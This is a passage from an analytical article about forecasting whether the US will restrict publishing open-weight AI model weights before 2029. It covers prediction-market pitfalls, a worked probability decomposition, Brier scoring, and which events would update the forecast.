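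Betting sites usually avoid this problem by writing their own definition. Accrue's *Will OpenAI release an open source model in 2025?* describes a market that required only that OpenAI publish the weights of a model at least as advanced as GPT-3. But a definition doesn't help if traders ignore it. Manifold's *Will SB 1047 become law?* also covered whether Meta would release Llama 4 under an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache. In November 2025 traders gave a 93% chance that the bill would fail and Llama 4 would be open, though Meta's Llama licences had long restricted how people could use the models. They were apparently betting on how the market's creator would rule. They also argued about which model counted as "Llama 4", since Meta had published two smaller versions but not the largest. Traders still gave SB 1047 a 1.2% chance of becoming law more than a year after the governor had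 vetoed it.

The word "ban" is no easier to define. The creator of the question about prominent politicians decided that a call to stop all releases above GPT-4's level of computing would count, even if the politician did not object to smaller models. A trader who read "ban" more literally would have chosen a different price.

Restrictions also depend on rare incidents, which can make a sensible forecast obsolete within a day. The 17% price was from 15 July 2026. The next day Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and Hugging Face disclosed its breach, and within a week officials were reportedly discussing a ban. A forecaster on 15 July could have allowed for the chance of a shock like this but could not have foreseen these particular events.

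Forecasters have underestimated how quickly open models would improve. A question by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, copied to Manifold, was based on a steady delay of about 24 months between the best closed model and an open model that matched it. But his latest example, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3 model, were released only about 16 months apart. After DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 within months, one trader called a delay of 24 months or more almost mathematically impossible. Anyone who had relied on the 24-month delay would have expected dangerous open models, and pressure for rules, much later than they came.

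The error can also go the other way. In November 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 54% chance that someone would publish an open model with at least 2.5 trillion weights before July 2026. Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, on 27 July, nearly four weeks too late to count. The traders had a good idea of where the technology was heading, and they would have looked right if the model had come out a month earlier.

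These forecasting errors are harder to correct because there are few independent cases to learn from. A weather forecaster gets a result every day and can learn that their 70% forecasts come true only half the time. OpenAI has returned to open-weight language models only once, and four questions about the same release don't give four independent results, because they all test the same belief.

Finally, forecasts can change what they predict. If safety advocates believe Scott Alexander's prediction that a ban will follow the first serious incident, they have less reason to campaign for one earlier, and an early ban becomes less likely. The model researcher Nathan Lambert argues that calls for bans will continue but a ban would be impossible to implement because another country would train and publish the models (4o4 AI's *My bets on open models mid 2026*). A legislator who accepts his argument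 has less reason to propose a ban. A developer that expects restrictions might add safeguards, which makes the restrictions less necessary, or rush to publish before they take effect.

### A worked forecast

The following forecast is illustrative. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone asks:

*Before 1 January 2029, will the US federal government adopt a binding rule that forbids publishing the weights of some general-purpose AI models, or requires a licence to publish them?*

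The question needs resolution criteria, the conditions that determine whether the answer is yes. The criteria below draw on RAND's question about export controls and Polymarket's question about a ban.

- A law, regulation or executive order counts if it imposes the duty itself. Proposals, recommendations and voluntary programmes don't count.
- The rule must apply to a class of developers or models, not to one company.
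- The date of adoption decides, even if the rule takes effect later or a court suspends it.
- A rule that never mentions open weights counts if the agency responsible states in writing that it applies to publishing them.
- Restrictions only on who may use a model don't count.

It is worth trying the criteria on real cases before anyone makes a forecast.

| Case | Would it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
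| Export rule of January 2025 | No | It exempted published weights |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | No | It covered two closed models from one company |
| Proposed ban on Chinese models in federal systems, if adopted | No | It would restrict use |
| Senator Hawley's 2025 bill against AI exports to China, if passed | Only if officials applied it to published weights | Anything published worldwide also reaches China |

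Polymarket's question would have counted a ban on using a model, and RAND's required a rule to take effect before the deadline. Their probabilities are therefore useful as rough comparisons but should not be copied into this forecast.

The next step is to split the question, because a serious incident would change the politics so much. Here an incident means an attack that investigators trace to an open-weight model and that kills someone or costs at least $1 billion. Assume a 30% chance of one before 2029, a 40% chance of a rule if it happens, and a 5% chance of a rule if it doesn't. Then

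P(rule) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.035 = 0.155

or 15.5%. Of this, 12 points depend on an incident, so if a rule does come, there is about a 77% chance that an incident happened too.

The 40% has to allow for incidents that happen late in the period and leave less time for a rule. Suppose an incident in the first 18 months leads to a rule 50% of the time, and one in the last six months only 10% of the time. If incidents are equally likely throughout the two years, the average is 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 40%.

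The 5% can be roughly checked against a June 2025 forecast by RAND's crowd, who gave a 1% chance that Congress would pass any substantive AI regulation in the remaining seven months of the year. At that rate, the chance over two years would be about 3.4%. The worked question is narrower because it concerns only the publication of weights, but broader because it includes rules that agencies and the president can make without Congress. So 5% is plausible, but 2% or 10% would be too.

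Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most.

| Assumption | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident (30%) | 10% | 8.5% | 60% | 26% |
| Chance of a rule after an incident (40%) | 20% | 9.5% | 60% | 21.5% |
| Chance of a rule without an incident (5%) | 1% | 12.7% | 15% | 22.5% |

Two people who disagree about the forecast can use this table to find out why. Someone who shares Alexander's confidence might put the chance of a rule after an incident at 95%, which raises the forecast to 32%. So even someone who is nearly sure how Washington would react should think a rule before 2029 unlikely, unless they also expect an incident. The chance of an incident depends on the abilities of open models and the state of cyber defence, so it is more useful to argue about those than about politics.

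### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score for the 15.5% forecast is (0.155 − 0)², or 0.024, if no rule comes, and (0.155 − 1)², or 0.714, if one does. The next table compares this forecast with others someone might have made.

| Forecast | Score if no rule comes | Score if a rule comes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.903 |
| 15.5% | 0.024 | 0.714 |
| 26% | 0.068 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

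Even if 15.5% was the right probability, the person who gave it will score worse than someone with a worse forecast, whether or not a rule comes. The most likely result is that no rule comes, and then the person who said 5% scores better. If a rule does come, the person who said 50% gets the best score in the table, though that answer may have reflected no knowledge at all.

A single result also barely helps an observer decide whom to trust. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that 5% and 15.5% are equally likely to be right. The chance of seeing no rule was 95% if 5% was right and 84.5% if 15.5% was right, so when no rule comes, the observer's confidence in 5% rises only from 50% to 53%. A rule would raise confidence in 15.5% from 50% to about 76%, which would still leave a lot of doubt.

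Telling these two forecasters apart takes many questions. If the true probability is always 15.5%, the forecaster who says so scores better by 0.011 on average (0.105²), while the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.076. For the average difference to stand out from chance at the 95% level, the number of independent questions has to reach

*n* = (1.96 × 0.076 / 0.011)² ≈ 180

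*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compared language models with people on 464 general forecasting questions. The record on release policy has only four events, which is too few for a similar comparison.

Splitting the forecast helps a little because each part gets its own score. If 2029 begins with no incident and no rule, the 30% scores 0.09 and the 5% scores 0.0025, while the 40% remains untested. Forecasters could also answer smaller questions every few months, such as whether a committee will approve a licensing bill by June. Results would come sooner, and after a few years there might be enough to learn from.

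### What should change the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which events would raise or lower the forecast. Otherwise, they may be tempted to treat every headline as support for what they already think. The monitoring scheme in NTIA's *Recommendations* is a partial template for this.

Some obstacles to a rule are visible in advance. Besides the First Amendment argument, NTIA's *Policy Approaches* mentions that an American restriction would leave the risk in place unless other countries able to build such models restricted them too.

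Developers' own precautions also affect the forecast. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. If more families met all four, incidents might become less likely and Congress might see less need to act.

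Precautions can also lower the chance of a rule without lowering the risk much. On Manifold's question about whether politicians would call for a ban, one trader bet that none would, partly because he expected OpenAI's open model to have reasonably effective safeguards. After gpt-oss appeared, he thought he had been about half right. OpenAI had filtered the training data and published misuse tests but hadn't trained the model to resist tampering. He expected the steps OpenAI did take to be enough to stop politicians asking hard questions for a while, which he thought was bad for biosecurity.

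| What to watch for | Effect on the forecast | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators trace a deadly or billion-dollar attack to an open-weight model | Strongly up | The incident has happened, so the forecast moves to about 40% |
| Government tests find an open model equal to closed ones that developers restrict as dangerous | Up | An incident becomes more likely |
| An agency proposes licensing for published weights, or a committee approves such a bill | Strongly up | Most rules pass through these steps |
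| Officials extend pre-release testing to open-weight models | Slightly up | The government would have a procedure it could later make compulsory |
| A federal court rules that publishing weights is protected speech | Down | A rule would be harder to write and defend |
| Congress passes a law promoting American open models | Down | It would be awkward to restrict what the law promotes |
| Many more developers meet strict evaluation standards | Down | Incidents and political pressure both become less likely |
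| A year passes without an incident | Down | Less time remains for one |
| China bans the publication of dangerous weights | Unclear | Fewer dangerous models appear, but an American rule would achieve more |

Forecasters can estimate some of these effects. If the risk of an incident is the same every month, a 30% chance over two years falls to about 16% after a first year without an incident. This lowers the forecast from 15.5% to about 11%. The forecast falls further if the forecaster also reduces the other two assumptions because there is less time to make a rule.

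The Chinese ban is harder to assess because it changes two assumptions in opposite directions. Suppose it cuts the chance of an incident from 30% to 25% but raises the chance of a rule after one from 40% to 45%. The forecast is then 15%, so an event that would dominate the news for a week might hardly change it.

A sign's weight depends on how much more often it appears when a rule is coming than when one isn't. Suppose a committee approves a licensing bill in 2027, and such approvals occur in half of the cases that end in a rule but only a tenth of those that don't. The starting forecast of 15.5% means odds of 0.155 to 0.845, or about 0.18. Approval is five times as likely when a rule is coming, so the odds rise to 0.92, a probability of 48%. A senator's speech demanding a ban is much weaker evidence, because senators often make such speeches even when no rule follows. If one occurs in 90%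 of the cases that end in a rule and 70% of those that don't, the speech raises the forecast only from 15.5% to 19%.
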